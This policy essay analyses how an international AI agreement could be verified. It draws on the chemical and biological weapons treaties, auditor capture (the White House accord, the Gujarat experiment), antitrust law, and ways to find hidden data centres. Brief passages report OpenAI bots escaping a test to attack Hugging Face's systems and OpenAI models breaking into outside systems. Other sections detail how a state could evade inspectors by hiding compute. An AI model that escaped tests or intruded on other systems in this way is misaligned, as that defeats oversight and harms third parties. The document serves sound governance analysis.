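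The value of companies' secrets explains more. A drug company could lose years of research if one microbe were stolen, while much of the chemical industry sold bulk products that its competitors already knew how to make. But some chemical companies had valuable secrets too, and managed access was enough to reassure them. In CSIS's *Resuscitating the Bioweapons Ban* (2004), 14 experts from the American drug and biotechnology industries argued that managed access could work for their own plants. They designed a five-day inspection with a tour, interviews and cross-checks of records, in which companies could black out confidential data unrelated to the treaty. They doubted the common claim that nobody could verify a ban on biological weapons, and pointed out that the US government had never carried out the thorough assessment of inspections that a 1999 law required. Nobody has shown that their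 plan would work, but it suggests that the industry could have taken a different position from PhRMA's in the 1990s.

The difficulty of telling permitted from forbidden work is harder to dismiss. Negotiators could list sarin as a chemical with almost no peaceful use and limit it to a set number of kilograms, but a similar limit on anthrax would have done little. Better relations with drug companies would not have changed this. Mahley's complaint that inspections would find nothing useful was therefore partly about biology, even if weak inspection rules made the problem worse.

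Concern for their reputations gave chemical and drug companies opposite incentives. After Agent Orange, a chemical company could improve its reputation by supporting a ban on chemical weapons. Drug companies were already known for curing people, so inspections could do little to improve their reputation and risked a damaging headline.

Tucker emphasises early involvement as the explanation, and it fits the record well. Chemical companies had 14 years to shape the text before negotiators finished it in 1992, while drug companies were still largely outside the process three years into the protocol talks. It is less clear whether involvement won the companies' support or depended on it. The chemical association began to support a ban in the same year the government invited it in, and it already had its own reasons to do so. Involvement may have worked mainly because the companies were willing.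 Still, PhRMA had asked in 1996 to be a full partner of the government, and the joint paper of 2000 shows that talking to critics could narrow the disagreement.

Companies could make an agreement easier or harder to reach, but for both chemical and biological weapons, the government's own choices affected how well inspections would work at least as much as the companies did. American officials brought the chemical industry in early, but they mishandled the Pfizer visit and kept PhRMA at a distance. They also did damage where industry supported them, by delaying the chemical declarations and adding exemptions.

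### How AI companies compare

Few industries would be easier to bring together than frontier AI developers. The five American companies and six Chinese ones could meet directly and would not need an association to speak for them. But they have more at stake than chemical companies did in the activity that inspectors would check. Chemical companies had already stopped making chemical weapons, whereas AI developers create their main product through large training runs. They would accept an agreement that only requires notice of those runs much more easily than one that limits them.

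Frontier AI developers' secrets resemble those of drug companies. A model's weights can be worth billions of dollars, and anyone who copies the file has the whole model, just as a thief who takes a few cells of an insulin-producing microbe can grow more. Inspectors can count chips without access to the weights, but repeating part of a training run involves using them.

Telling permitted from forbidden work is harder for AI than for chemical weapons but easier than for biological weapons. An agreement can set a threshold in computing operations, much as the chemical treaty sets thresholds in tonnes, so inspectors would not have to guess what a developer intended. They would still have to establish what the chips had done, which is harder than measuring the contents of a tank.

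Concern for their public image could lead AI companies to cooperate. In 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Their companies would find it awkward to then oppose all outside checks.

The companies have so far accepted fairly modest oversight. In July 2025 the European Union published a voluntary code of practice under its AI Act, in which developers of the most capable models agree to report on their safety measures to a European regulator and, in many cases, let outside experts test the models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, and xAI signed the part on safety, while Meta refused and said the code created legal uncertainty. Four of the five leading American developers were willing to let a friendly authority check some of their claims. No developer is known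 to have offered to let a rival state's inspectors into its data centres, even after the companies' leading figures appealed in July 2026 for research on pacing tools.

Chip makers have been more guarded. Nvidia argued publicly in August 2025 that chips should have no kill switches or secret means of access, because hackers could exploit them. It plans to require some foreign cloud companies to use its own location tool. This suggests that it is more comfortable with checks it designs and runs than with ones a government builds into its products, but a rival state would trust Nvidia's checks less.

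There is no draft treaty yet, so negotiators still have time to involve all these companies early. They could begin with trial inspections at a few data centres, run by the companies' own governments, before foreign inspectors visit. The chemical industry learned from such trials what inspectors needed to see. The Pfizer visit shows the danger of starting with a rival country's officials and poor preparation. But early involvement would also give the companies a chance to write weak rules, a risk illustrated by the drug industry's demands on access.

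An AI agreement could also copy the chemical treaty's trade rule. If members sold advanced chips only to other members, companies in a country that stayed out would lose suppliers or customers, and so have reason to press their government to join. This would work best on countries that depend on imported chips. It would give American developers little reason to want the agreement, since most of their chips come from American designers. China would lose less from exclusion as its own chip production grew.

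China's AI companies might not need to take part from the start. No Chinese chemical association signed the Canberra statement, yet by 2024 the OPCW had carried out 500 industry inspections in China, about a tenth of the world total. But those inspectors worked for an international organisation, and they were not inspecting the technology on which China and the United States compete most directly.

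Both governments also use commercial AI for defence and intelligence. If developers share data centres with defence and intelligence agencies, the agencies may object to inspections that the developers would accept, as the Pentagon and the CIA had reason to do in 2001. Moving government work to separate sites would help, but only if the government agreed to the move.

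## Keeping inspected companies from controlling the checks

Companies that help design inspections, as the chemical industry did, can make them workable but can also weaken them. Capture happens when those being checked shape the rules, evidence or judgement in their own favour. It can happen without bribery, because someone who has spent ten years at an AI developer may sincerely find that developer's idea of a reasonable check convincing.

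AI companies could gain this kind of influence by writing the technical standards, employing most of the people who understand the systems, or choosing and paying the auditors. They may also matter so much to their government that it protects them. An agreement signed at the White House in September 2026 gives some early evidence on all four possibilities.

### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control. Each company monitors its models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with biological weapons, and for attempts to break into outside systems. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, and an outside auditor or evaluator assesses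 it independently. A committee of independent directors receives all the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves. In October the government's AI task force warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*), but the accord includes no stated consequences for a company that ignores it (The News International, 2026, *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?*).

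The accord also had no deadlines until 3 December, when the White House published those listed in Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

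Each company chooses its own auditor. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes text calling for companies to "partner with" one, and the auditor reports to a committee of the company's own board. The companies have promised to announce only one item on the December list, the roadmap, so the public may never see what the auditors find. Voluntary pledges that President Biden obtained from seven companies in 2023 had a similar gap. They called for outside oversight without detailing who would do the auditing, O'Brien and Miller reported at the time.

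The accord covers safety controls, not the size of training runs, and no foreign government takes part, so it would not verify anything in the reference case. But it shows what terms the leading American companies accept when their government leaves most of the details to them.

### Who writes the standards

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices for AI safety. If their auditors apply those standards, the companies will be audited against rules they wrote themselves.

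A small technical choice can weaken a rule without anyone breaking it. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations for pretraining and 4 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning. The total is 1.2 × 10^26, so in the reference case the developer would have to declare the run. If the standard counted only pretraining, the same run would be under the threshold, and even a perfect inspection would find no violation.

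Companies can obtain such a standard more easily when there are few of them. The economist Mancur Olson explained why in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Suppose a weaker rule would save an industry $60 million a year, and a campaign for it costs $5 million. If six companies share the savings equally, each gains $10 million, so any one of them would pay for the whole campaign. If there are 600, each gains $100,000 and would rather let another company pay. Trade associations can overcome this problem, as the chemical industry's did, but six AI companies have little need for one.

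Excluding the companies would be a mistake, because they often know best whether a rule can work. A White House official quoted in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) defended their role by saying that "these people are not 12-year-olds". The same official complained that the companies had not agreed on anything, which suggests that even six companies may be slow to reach a shared position.

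A better safeguard is to let companies advise while others decide. *Principles for Good Governance in Corporate Standards*, an open letter about climate standards, includes several ideas that would also apply here. No single interest group should dominate, industry should have no part in selecting the members who represent everyone else, and a standards body should be able to show what it did with each piece of advice. If a company proposed leaving out reinforcement learning, for example, the record would show the proposal and the company's name.

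### Who employs the experts

An inspectorate needs people who can tell an unusual training run from a disguised one, and most people with that skill work or have worked for developers. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people from frontier laboratories are well suited to evaluate models.

An investigation by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, shows how difficult it can be to keep inspectors clearly independent of the companies they inspect. In July hundreds of OpenAI's bots escaped from a test and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and METR investigated. Curi reports that one of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who later joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. METR says that he joined after the investigation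 ended and that it takes no funding from frontier laboratories. None of this shows that the investigation was biased, but a rival government that had to rely on its findings would ask whether it was.

Rules on conflicts of interest can miss such ties. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators, sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations in its AEF-1 standard. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the standard's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. Donors to evaluators can also hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Evaluators who hope to work with the same company again have another reason to be lenient, and declaring their interests doesn't remove it. Bak-Coleman also calls the evaluations clearly captured. The gaps don't support a claim that strong, because they show what an evaluator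 could do undetected without showing that any evaluator did it.

An expert who offends one of only six possible employers puts a much larger share of future jobs at risk than if there were fifty. Competition between the six offsets this a little, because a company may be glad to hire someone who found fault with its rival.

An international inspectorate could offer its staff long careers and bar them from working for any inspected company for some years after they leave. The chemical weapons inspectorate, by contrast, has generally limited staff to seven years. This keeps people from getting too comfortable in their jobs, but it also sends them back to the job market, where the companies they inspected may be hiring.

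Evaluators also depend on companies for access and explanations. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are developing faster than the methods for evaluating them. An auditor may therefore have to ask the developer's own staff what a test result means. In the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, evaluators and researchers ask for the same access as a company's highly privileged employees and for private conversations with its staff. This would make a domestic evaluator less dependent on the company, but neither the United States nor China would give the other's inspectors such access.

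### Who picks and pays the auditor

The best evidence on this question comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, those in heavily polluting industries had hired private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment, which they describe in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants to a new system, while the rest kept the old one.

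| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant chooses | Random assignment |
| Payment | The plant pays a fee it has negotiated | A common fund pays a fixed fee |
| Checks on the auditor | No regular rechecks | Another team repeats about a fifth of the readings, chosen at random |
| Reward for accuracy | None | Higher pay for accurate readings, in the second year |

The researchers also had independent teams take measurements at plants in both groups. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates (dust and soot). The independent teams found that 59% did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit.

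Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant was within the limit. In response, plants cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between plants, and the worst polluters made most of the cuts. Auditors who worked under both systems also reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

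The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much random assignment would achieve without the common fund or the rechecks. The rechecks were probably a strong deterrent. If another team repeats one reading in five, an auditor who falsifies ten readings has an 89% chance of having at least one of them rechecked (1 − 0.8^10).

The White House accord resembles the old system because the company that hires an auditor also decides whether to hire it again. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, adds that the accord does not define who may audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Her firm sells such audits and would gain from stricter rules, as would the auditor who writes in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) that careful auditors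 need protection from being undercut by careless ones. Their concerns still fit the Gujarat results, which are what one would expect if auditors competed to please the plants.

Weak audits can be worse than none. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than it protects people. A company can cite a favourable report when a regulator or court asks what precautions it took.

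The signatories of the evaluators' letter would forbid payment that depends on the findings. This rule is sensible, but a company could comply by paying a fixed fee and then choose a different evaluator the next year. The signatories also call for funding that would continue after an unflattering report, which a common fund could provide. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, wants auditors to report to a federal agency instead of the company's leaders, according to The News International. That would stop a company from suppressing a report, but if the company still chose the auditor, the report might contain little that the company would want to hide.

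Gujarat's auditors had hundreds of plants as potential clients and still misreported their readings, so a large number of companies does not keep auditors honest. With only six companies, the temptation to misreport would probably be stronger, because an auditor that lost one client would lose a sixth of the market. But the remedy would also be easier to run, because one office could collect a levy from all six, assign the auditors and have a second team recheck every audit. The main difficulty would be a shortage of auditors. If only three firms were competent, each would know that it would be assigned to the same company again every three years on average.

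Two rival states could adapt the method by agreeing on a pool of technical experts and drawing names at random for each inspection. Each state would want the right to reject people it suspected of spying. A cap on rejections would stop a state from using that right to remove the most capable experts.

### When a state protects its companies

In the reference case, China would send its own inspectors, so American developers could not choose who inspects them. This avoids the problem Gujarat's regulator had. The developers could still influence their own government, which would decide how much the inspectors saw and how to answer their suspicions.

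The fewer companies a country has at the frontier, the more it loses by punishing one. OpenAI had about 28% of the compute that the five leading American developers used at the end of 2025. If the US government suspended all of OpenAI's training over an undeclared run, it would hold back more than a quarter of its leading developers' capacity, which would benefit China. If the US had fifty developers of equal size, suspending one would hold back only 2%.

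The US government is not a neutral supervisor either. The director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission lead its AI task force, as Ruberry reports in *Trump unveils AI task force* (2026). An intelligence chief has good reason to want AI developed safely, but also to want American companies well ahead of China's. The Chinese government has even more control over its developers, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether a company had persuaded officials to obstruct an inspection or officials had ordered the company to obstruct it.

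American shipbuilders tried to use this influence against an arms agreement in 1927. That year the United States, Britain and Japan met in Geneva to negotiate limits on cruisers and smaller warships. Three large shipbuilders (Bethlehem, Newport News and American Brown Boveri) paid the lobbyist William Shearer about $25,000 to attend. He gave reporters and naval officers arguments against the British position and presented himself as an independent expert. The conference ended without an agreement.

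The public learned about the arrangement in 1929, and only because Shearer sued the shipbuilders for more than $250,000 that he said they still owed him. A Senate subcommittee then questioned the companies' executives, who said they had sent him as an observer. Fewer cruisers would have meant fewer orders, and the three companies could easily share the cost of sending him because there were so few of them.

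Shearer claimed credit for the failure, but he probably had little to do with it. Britain wanted many light cruisers to protect its trade routes, while the US Navy wanted fewer and larger ones, and neither would compromise. In 1930 the three countries agreed on cruiser limits in London, although the shipbuilders' interests had not changed. The affair is stronger evidence that companies will pay to influence arms talks in secret than that they can make the talks fail.

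Disclosure is the obvious safeguard against another lobbyist like Shearer. In 1936 Congress required lobbyists for subsidised shipbuilders and shipping lines to disclose who employed them and what they earned. An AI agreement could require the same of every adviser and expert at the talks. To stop a government from suppressing a bad report on one of its own companies, inspectors could send each finding to both governments at the same time. Small penalties would also be more credible than large ones, because a government that would never close OpenAI might agree to pause one training run for a month.

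### Rivals as monitors

A serious counterargument is that companies in a small industry watch one another closely. The economist George Stigler analyzed in *A Theory of Oligopoly* (1964) when companies that have agreed to keep prices high can catch a member that secretly offers discounts. The companies cannot see the discounts, but they can see their own customers leaving. Since some customers always leave, each company has to judge whether it has lost more than usual.

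Suppose that each company has 100 customers, and that each customer has a 20% chance of leaving in a given year. A company then expects to lose 20, with a standard deviation of

√(100 × 0.2 × 0.8) = 4

Now suppose one company cheats and lures away 18 extra customers, spread evenly over its rivals. In an industry of three, the two rivals each lose nine more customers than normal, which is 2.25 standard deviations and easy to notice. In an industry of ten, the nine rivals each lose two more than normal, which is half a standard deviation and would go unnoticed. If the rivals pooled their records, the loss would be easier to detect in both cases, but it would still stand out much more in the industry of three (3.2 standard deviations) than in the industry of ten (1.5).

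Stigler's reasoning applies fairly well to a rule on releasing models. A company that sold a model without the agreed tests would take customers from competitors who had waited, and those competitors would complain. The reasoning applies less well to the reference case, because an undeclared training run takes no customers from competitors until the model goes on sale. If the company kept the model for its own research, competitors might never lose customers to it directly. They would have to notice other signs, such as a burst of hiring, a large chip order or unexpectedly fast progress.

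Some rivals, such as Google and SpaceXAI, are in a better position to notice violations because they rent chips to Anthropic. Elon Musk has suggested that American and Chinese laboratories review each other's models. Curi reports that some people consider this unlikely because the competition is fierce. A competitor would have the expertise to review a model and little reason to be lenient, but it would learn valuable secrets and might exaggerate what it found. It would be safer for rivals to send tips to inspectors, who would then check them.

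Rivals will also enforce only the rules they want to keep. If obeying a limit costs the other developers money, they have good reason to report one that secretly breaks it. But if all six would prefer a lenient audit, none gains by exposing the others, and a small group can settle on staying silent as easily as Stigler's companies settled on a price. An American developer might also hesitate to give evidence about another American developer to a body that includes China.

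### Staff and stock-market filings

Employees know things that competitors can only guess. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) recounts a New York Times report, published on the day of the White House signing, that OpenAI's executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before its models began breaking into outside systems. Earlier in September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and said that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Both cases show that a company's leaders cannot count on everyone's loyalty, though neither involved a hidden training run. News may also spread faster in a small community where people know each other and change jobs often than in a large one.

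Securities law is another source of information, because American companies that sell shares to the public must describe their main business risks and can be sued if they mislead investors. Anthropic's prospectus, which leaked in September, warned that the company's technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". A developer seems very unlikely to volunteer such a warning to a foreign inspector.

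Filings are much less useful for finding a single run. A run at the threshold would take at least 28 million H100-hours, which would cost about $70 million at $2.50 an hour. That is too little to stand out in the accounts of a company that spends tens of billions of dollars a year. The accounts are also quarterly, and a conglomerate such as Google need not report what each training run costs. Investors would learn of a secret run from a filing only if the company considered it a serious legal or financial risk and disclosed it honestly.

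### The antitrust suit

Companies that monitor one another need to exchange information. Competition law discourages this because such exchanges can also help companies maintain a cartel, which was the subject of Stigler's theory.

On 18 September 2026, subscribers to AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to slow AI development. The subscribers cite public support for a slowdown by the companies' leaders as evidence, according to the Associated Press article *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Customers who pay for better models have some reason to object if the makers all agree to improve them more slowly.

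The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Competitors may behave alike without breaking it, so the subscribers will have to show that the companies reached an understanding rather than merely held the same opinion. Court decisions since the 1960s also protect companies that jointly ask the government for a law, even one that would reduce competition. Asking the government for a slowdown is therefore much safer than privately agreeing to delay the next model. The companies' statements may do both, which makes the suit awkward for the companies.

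Having only a few developers increases the legal risk of agreements between them. If two of fifty developers agreed to train more slowly, customers could turn to the other 48. But when a few companies make most of the best models, an agreement among them affects nearly everyone, and a court would judge it more harshly.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver to cover talks on safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI said that safety work did not need to wait for one. A waiver could help because a company that loses a private antitrust suit can owe three times the damage it caused, so cautious lawyers may forbid even harmless conversations. But it could also protect companies that agreed to hold back cheaper products or wrote safety standards that newcomers could not afford to meet. Most antitrust experts who answered a US Chamber of Commerce question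 for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

Guidance could come fairly quickly. Companies can already describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask whether it would object. A 1984 law also limits damages over joint research to actual losses if companies report the research to the government in advance. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, attended the task force's December meeting with the accord's signatories. That may reassure the companies about his agency, which enforces competition law, but private customers could still sue.

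The reference case would avoid much of this trouble. If a statute required every developer to declare large runs, declaring them would be a legal duty rather than collusion. Each developer would send its declaration to the inspectors, who would have no reason to share its training plans with the other companies. Companies could still report suspicions about each other to the inspectors. They would need legal protection mainly for their joint meetings on technical standards, and a public record of those meetings would make it easier to recognise both a cartel and regulatory capture.

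## Finding work outside the declared sites and companies

Counting chips, checking workloads and auditing companies all start from something inspectors already know about. Even a perfect inspection of every declared data centre would not show whether someone is training a model in an undeclared one. Having few frontier developers does little to narrow the search for undeclared sites, because any warehouse with enough electricity could hold the chips.

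### Iraq before 1991

Nuclear inspectors learned about this problem in Iraq. During the 1980s, the International Atomic Energy Agency inspected Iraq's declared nuclear material about twice a year, mostly at Tuwaitha, a research centre near Baghdad. Under the rules of the time, inspectors went to agreed points in declared buildings and compared the reactor fuel there with Iraq's records, which matched. In other buildings on the same site, Iraqi scientists were working on ways to enrich uranium for a bomb, and Iraq was building a full enrichment plant at Tarmiya, a site it had not declared.

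The programme came to light only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991 and the United Nations Security Council gave inspectors the right to go almost anywhere. A defector described the equipment, and in June inspectors photographed trucks carrying it away while Iraqi soldiers fired over the inspectors' heads. American intelligence had not done much better than the agency. The American target list contained two nuclear sites when the air war began, but inspectors later found more than 20.

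### What the Additional Protocol changed

In 1997 the agency's board approved the Additional Protocol, which each state accepts separately. Until then, declarations had mainly covered nuclear material and the buildings that held it. States that accept the Protocol also declare their uranium mines, factories for centrifuge parts, exports of specialised equipment, related research that uses no nuclear material, and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can visit these places at short notice and swab surfaces to test for traces of uranium. If outside information conflicts with the declaration, they can ask to take samples elsewhere.

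An AI agreement could copy the wider declaration by requiring states to list chip purchases, large power connections and retired data centres as well as the sites now training models. A violator would then have to keep several sets of false records consistent. The wipe test would be harder to copy, because particles of enriched uranium can stay in a room for years, while a training run leaves nothing behind once the operator has erased the files and removed the chips.

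The Protocol has worked best in states that wanted to comply. South Korea disclosed in 2004, months after the Protocol took effect there, that its scientists had secretly enriched a tiny amount of uranium four years earlier. Iran signed the Protocol but stopped applying it in 2006. Its underground enrichment plant at Fordow became public in 2009, after Western intelligence agencies found it. As Baker and colleagues point out, the IAEA has often learned of violations from national intelligence services rather than through its own work.

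### What satellites and power records could find

Koopmanschap and Barten examine how well each search method works as the hidden site gets smaller. The sharpest change comes at about 10 megawatts, which is enough to power roughly 10,000 H100s. A site drawing that much power needs cooling towers or large chillers, but its building may cover only 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside a small building looks unusual.

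| H100-equivalents | Power | View from above | Ordinary sites with similar demand | Outlook if nobody hides the site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | about 130 MW | Large campus | Big factories and data centres | Easy to find |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers | 335–1,325 data centres, plus factories and cryptocurrency mines | Mostly findable |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on a hospital or hotel | Thousands of data centres, many other businesses | Much harder |
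| 100 | 0.1 MW | One 12-metre container | Millions of businesses | Nothing distinctive to see |

The 10-megawatt boundary comes from a single open study, which is weak evidence on which to base a treaty. The study's software recognised every larger data centre in the test images and missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better, with sharper images and more staff. But in the reference case, a site just below the boundary could still reach the threshold within a year. Ten linked sites of 1,000 each could do the same work if the developer accepted slower communication between them, and each would be well below the boundary.

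These estimates also assume that the owner does not try to hide the site. If the owner does, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out a secret site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the upper end would be difficult. The best upper limit comes from chip records, which leave perhaps a million chips without a known owner.

Infrared images add some information because chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, but an owner can move that heat somewhere less conspicuous. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) studied an extreme case, a training site with 100,000 H100-equivalents on the seabed. They think satellites would be unlikely to detect its heat except in shallow, calm water. Satellites would have a better chance of detecting the site during construction, which needs some of the world's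 roughly 60 cable-laying ships, as well as shipyards that can build pressure hulls.

Repairs would be the owner's biggest problem. Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. Fixing faults of this kind often requires someone to unplug a part and plug it back in. Teague and colleagues conclude that a violator would more likely build underground or disguise the site as another kind of industry.

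Power records can reveal a site that satellites miss. Demand from an office building falls at night, while a training site draws almost the same power around the clock. Smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw steady power, and American officials have identified 137 such mines. Inspectors would also need the records of local utilities, which a state hiding a site could falsify or withhold. The state might also power the site without using the grid. Scher and Thiergart note that the reactors on some aircraft carriers can generate as much electricity as 100,000 H100s use.

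### Suppliers, employees and spies

Anyone building a secret data centre has to buy transformers, cooling units and network switches, as well as chips, before the site uses any power. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) suggest comparing customs records and large payments with the needs of declared sites. If a region imports far more equipment than its known data centres could use, inspectors could start looking there. The method works best against a country that depends on imports, so it would reveal little about a Chinese site filled with Huawei chips.

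People are harder to keep quiet than equipment. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors named in technical reports: 287 for GPT-4, 529 for Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's first Gemini models. Suppose that each person on a secret project has a 1% chance of revealing it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.99^287 ≈ 94%

for a team the size of GPT-4's, but only 26% for a team of 30. The real figures could be much lower, because a government would choose loyal people and watch them. AI systems that do more of the engineering would also let it use a smaller team. Still, this is one of the few methods that does not depend on the size of the building, and spreading a run over many sites may bring in more people who could talk.

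Inspectors could encourage whistleblowers. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties that result from their information. In one case, three people shared $83 million for revealing how Merrill Lynch had misused customers' money. A payment of that size might tempt an engineer on a secret AI project, but it would not protect them from being imprisoned for speaking. Wasil and colleagues therefore suggest regular in-person interviews, so that employees can speak without having to find a safe way to reach the inspectors.

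A small industry makes undeclared work easier to detect. If most people who can train a frontier model work for about a dozen companies, others may notice when 50 of those people leave for jobs they won't describe. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission and warned Stalin that they must be working on a bomb. But frontier developers already publish much less than they once did, so a similar silence would be a weaker clue now.

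### Where to send inspectors

A satellite image or a tip gives grounds for suspicion, but someone has to look inside the building to confirm it. An AI agreement would need challenge inspections, which let one state request an inspection of a suspected site in another. Writing the right to request them into a treaty is not enough, since no state has ever used that right under the chemical weapons treaty. A request may expose the intelligence source behind it, and an inspection that finds nothing embarrasses the state that asked.

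Inspectors could also visit possible hiding places at random. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) considers American industrial plants as hosts for hidden groups of 16 to 2,048 chips, and estimates how many visits would give a 95% chance of finding at least one group. Spreading the same number of chips over more plants reduces the number of visits needed. As a hypothetical example, suppose a violator hides 8,192 chips in groups of 2,048 at four of 1,000 large plants. By the arithmetic used earlier for altered servers, inspectors would need about 530 visits. If the violator instead hid the chips in groups of 16 at 512 of the plants, six visits would be enough.

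A group of 16 chips needs only about 20 kilowatts and could go almost anywhere. Inspectors would need about 580 visits if there were 100,000 possible buildings, and about 5,800 if there were a million. Splitting up the chips makes training slower, and it helps the violator only if it adds enough new hiding places.

Coe and Vaynman's point that monitoring need not be perfect applies here too. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* uses a simpler condition under which cheating pays:

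chance of being caught × penalty < chance of escaping × gain

To deter a violation, inspectors need a 50% chance of catching the violator if the penalty is as large as the gain, and a 20% chance if the penalty is four times as large. A state that expects a secret model to give it a decisive military lead may consider the gain larger than any penalty its rival could impose, and then even good odds of detection would not deter it.

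### How fast the compute requirement falls

The size of the site that inspectors have to find will not stay the same. At 40% of its top speed, an H100 performs about 3.5 × 10^21 operations in 100 days, so a run of 10^26 in that time needs about 29,000 H100s. Better training methods achieve the same capability with less compute. If the requirement falls by a factor k each year, then after t years a developer needs

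29,000 ÷ k^t

If the number of H100s needed to match a given model falls by a factor of three each year, a figure that people in the field often use, then matching a model that takes 29,000 H100s today would take about 1,100 after three years.

A newer estimate of k, from Patel and Han (2026), *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, is lower. They trained small models, combining public training recipes from each year between 2019 and 2025 with public text collections from each of those years. Better data reduced the compute needed for a given test score by a factor of 12, and better model recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. If the two gains multiply, the total is a factor of about 44 over six years, or k ≈ 1.9.

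| k | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 (Patel and Han, if the gains multiply) | 15,400 | 8,200 | 4,400 |
| 3 | 9,700 | 3,200 | 1,100 |
| 10 (an invented fast case) | 2,900 | 290 | 29 |

Patel and Han tested only pretraining with public methods, and their largest runs used 10^19 operations, ten million times fewer than the threshold. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements do little in small runs and much more in large ones. In his invented example, a design saves 10% of the operations needed at 10^20 and 75% at 10^25. The true k at the frontier may therefore be higher than 1.9. But a violator with a small hidden site would not get the full benefit of methods that work best at a large one, so the table may exaggerate how quickly small sites catch up.

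Chips improve as well. Scher and Thiergart estimate that computing per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 a year, so three years from now a site with the newest chips would need about a quarter of the electricity for the same work. At that rate, even with the lower value of k, the site needed for a 100-day run would shrink from 38 megawatts to below 10 in little more than a year. But the violator would need new chips, which a factory register would track best. With old H100s, the same reduction would take about two years.

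This means that a run below the threshold, which nobody has to declare, can produce a model that once needed a declared run. It doesn't reduce the number of chips a developer would have to hide for a run of 10^26 operations. To keep covering the same capability, negotiators would have to divide the threshold by k every year. After three years, it would fall from 10^26 to 1.5 × 10^25 operations with Patel and Han's figures, or to 3.7 × 10^24 with k = 3.

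*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes much lower thresholds. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and monitor those above 10^22. Ten H100 chips could finish a 10^22-operation run in a month, so inspectors would have to deal with more than a handful of companies.

### OpenAI's loss data

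Newer evidence suggests that progress in pretraining has recently sped up. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, November 2026) reported OpenAI's pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), written for METR, fitted two straight lines to results for models released since GPT-3.5. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times faster.

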